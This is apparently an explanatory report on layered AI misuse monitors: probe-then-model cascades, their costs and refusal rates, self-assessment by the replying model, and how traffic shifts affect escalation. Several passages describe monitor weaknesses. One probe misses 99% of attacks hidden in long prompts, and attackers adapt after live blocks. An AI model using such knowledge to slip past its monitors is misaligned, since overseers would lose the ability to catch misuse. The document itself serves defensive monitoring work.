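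The design couldn't save much more because its first stage had to read everything and cost a third as much per input as the second. Only about 10% of traffic reached the second stage, so the first accounted for 77% of the bill. Even with no escalations, the operator would have cut that bill by less than a quarter.

Replacing the small model with a probe nearly eliminated the computing needed for the first stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system used an eighth as much computing as the earlier cascade. If the previous system added 23% to the cost of inference, as its developers reported for the original version, this one adds less than 1%.

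Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* notes that users don't notice a false alarm at the first stage, because the system escalates the exchange instead of refusing it. The final refusal rate still rose from 0.036% to 0.050%, or about 140 more refusals per million queries. Anthropic highlights a drop from 0.38%, the rate published for the original version, but in its own comparison the previous system refused only 0.073% of queries. None of these figures is a false-positive rate, because some refusals are correct.

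For escalated exchanges, the final score combines the probe's score, weighted 55%, with the language model's, weighted 45%, and is then converted to a probability. Combining them helps because the probe's scores agreed less closely with the language model's than two language models' scores did with each other. On about 7,000 attempted attacks, such a combination did better than the language model alone at a hundredth of the cost. The researchers chose the best weights on the same attacks, which may slightly overstate the result, although equal weights did almost as well. In production, escalating 5.5% of exchanges brings the cost to about an eighteenth of running the language model on all of them, if escalated exchanges are of average length.

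OpenAI's biology monitor first uses a fast classifier to identify content related to biology, and only that content goes to a more expensive model that checks for harm. OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to select the content its Safety Reasoner evaluates. When the first stage filters by topic, the cost depends on how popular the topic is, so a surge in students studying for biology exams could raise it without any increase in misuse.

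Google DeepMind tested cascades in which a probe passes some prompts to a language model, using requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* measures a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The error was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.64% for the chosen probe. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error.

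These gains are uncertain. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers drew the cost curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, which favours the cascade. Their comparison of second stages is still informative, because Flash was a better choice than Pro at every cost even though they counted Pro's reasoning tokens as free.

*Beyond Linear Probes* builds the cascade's stages into the probe. Its classifier is a polynomial, which adds products of activations to the weighted sum that an ordinary probe computes. A monitor can evaluate the polynomial one term at a time, stopping after the simplest terms in clear cases and computing the rest only for ambiguous ones. This reduces the probe's compute, which is usually a tiny part of the total when the next stage is a language model.

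### Self-assessment by the model that wrote the reply

A language model can also assess a conversation by reusing the processing it did to reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude. When Claude finishes a reply, the results of processing the whole conversation are still in the server's cache. Anthropic then adds a short instruction asking Claude to state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. The user's conversation continues without this exchange.

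*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that an assessment takes about ten output tokens and adds less than 2% to the computing used for inference. A separate monitor would have to process the conversation from the beginning. Outside customers can't get the same saving as easily, because providers charge for reading cached text.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so true recall is lower if both miss the same kind of harm.

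According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends its safety team the accounts with several high-priority flags in one day. Grouping removes many false alarms. If errors are independent, an account with 20 harmless conversations has only a 0.1% chance of three or more false flags. The chance is higher for users such as security researchers, whose harmless conversations tend to look alike.

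Anthropic has used the method since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. It appears much less useful for blocking replies in real time. In a test that 凤凰网 describes, live blocking reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers learned from each block what to change.

In tests on four model sizes, the assessment's recall at a 1% false-positive rate ranged from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. An operator who moves traffic to a smaller model to save money would therefore also get a worse monitor.

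### A benchmark where most cascades gained no accuracy

Developers usually publish the cascades that worked. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) measured many combinations, including poor ones, under the same conditions. Decision models read a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. Each cascade accepted the decision model's answer if its probability was high enough and otherwise asked a second model.

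The second model was either Jev, a commercial decision model, or Gemma 4 31B, a language model. The researchers tested the cascades on 2,000 decisions from simulated office work, such as whether to pay an invoice, and on 600 requests to a virtual assistant, where the models had to choose each request's meaning from 150 options.

Of the 28 cascades in this comparison, 22 were no more accurate than the better of their two models. The other six were more accurate by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, but each gain was small enough to be due to chance. Eighteen of the 28 cost more than running the second model on everything.

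Jev and this-that-model-1.0, a small open model, show how much depends on the task:

| this-that-model-1.0, then Jev | Assistant requests | Office decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of this-that-model alone | 86.3% | 59.7% |
| Accuracy of Jev alone | 91.3% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy of the cascade | 92.7% | 73.1% |
| Share escalated | 25% | 94% |
| Cost compared with Jev alone | 0.43 | 1.19 |

On the office decisions, the small model cost about a quarter as much as Jev, so it had to settle at least a quarter of the questions to break even, but it settled only 6%. It did much better on the assistant requests, probably because its developers had built it from a model trained on that collection. Kev-9B, which wasn't trained on that collection, escalated 56% of the same requests to Jev. That cascade cost 8% more than Jev alone and was slightly less accurate.

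A cascade can be more accurate than its second model only if the first model does better than the second would on the questions it keeps. That rarely happens when the second model is stronger overall. It happened on the assistant requests, where this-that-model kept 450 questions and got eight more of them right than Jev would have.

The same comparison supports using cascades to save money. When this-that-model escalated 30% of the assistant requests to Gemma, the pair was as accurate as Gemma alone, at 94.2%, and cost 37% as much. Rafe and Das also cite an earlier cascade of automated judges that was nearly as accurate as its stronger judge alone, at a little over half the cost.

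They also chose each threshold on separate data, so their results are a fairer forecast of performance in use than the Gemini curves. But they chose it mainly for accuracy, so an operator willing to lose a point or two of accuracy could escalate less often. None of the tasks was safety monitoring, and their answers were much more evenly distributed than harmful and harmless messages are in real traffic. Clearing only the plainly harmless messages is an easier task for a first stage. The most relevant finding for an operator is that the same pair of models can cut the bill by more than half on one kind of traffic and raise it by a fifth on another.

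### How changed traffic raises escalation and cost

An operator sets the first stage's threshold on past traffic, and the escalation rate stays the same only while new traffic resembles that past traffic. The overall rate is an average of the rates for each type of item, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose deployment commands make up 5% of a coding agent's calls and the filter escalates 40% of them, while the rate for all calls is 8.5%. If customers' deployment commands rise to 20% of calls, the overall rate rises to 13.5%. With a second stage that costs 20 times as much as the filter, the cost per call rises from 2.7 to 3.7 units, even though the monitor hasn't changed and no customer has misused the agent.

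An increase in harmful actions affects the escalation rate much less than a change in safe traffic does. With auto mode's error rates, a tenfold rise in overeager actions, from 0.1% to 1% of calls, would add less than one percentage point to the escalation rate. A sudden increase in escalations is therefore more likely to come from a change in safe traffic than from more misuse.

Longer inputs can do more damage to the budget, because they can raise the escalation rate and the price of each escalation together. The Google DeepMind researchers trained these probes only on short prompts and then tested them on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens:

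| Probe | Safe short prompts flagged | Safe long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Linear probe with a running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Linear probe with a simple average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Probe that takes the highest score in each of 20 parts | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0% |

Suppose an operator uses the probe with a running average and escalates everything it flags. At first, every prompt has 5,000 tokens, and the second stage reads an average of 50 tokens per prompt received. Then 1% of prompts grow to 900,000 tokens. The escalation rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%, but the second stage now reads about 1,270 tokens per prompt received, 25 times as many. If the probe had kept its 1% false-positive rate on long prompts, the increase would have been less than threefold. An operator should therefore track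 the second stage's cost as well as its number of calls, and break both down by length and type of item.

Deliberate pressure on a cascade can also erode its savings.

When spending exceeds the budget, an operator can reduce it by raising the first stage's threshold, but the cascade will then miss more harm. Retraining the first stage on examples of the new traffic is usually better if there is time. Google DeepMind found that training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and that a better probe design gave similar accuracy without training on long prompts.

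A falling bill can also be a sign that a monitor is missing more attacks. The probe with a simple average flagged fewer safe prompts when they were long, so a shift towards long prompts would have lowered its escalation rate. But it also missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts. A reserved random sample, like the one in the budget example, can reveal this failure if it includes cleared items from the types of traffic that have grown.
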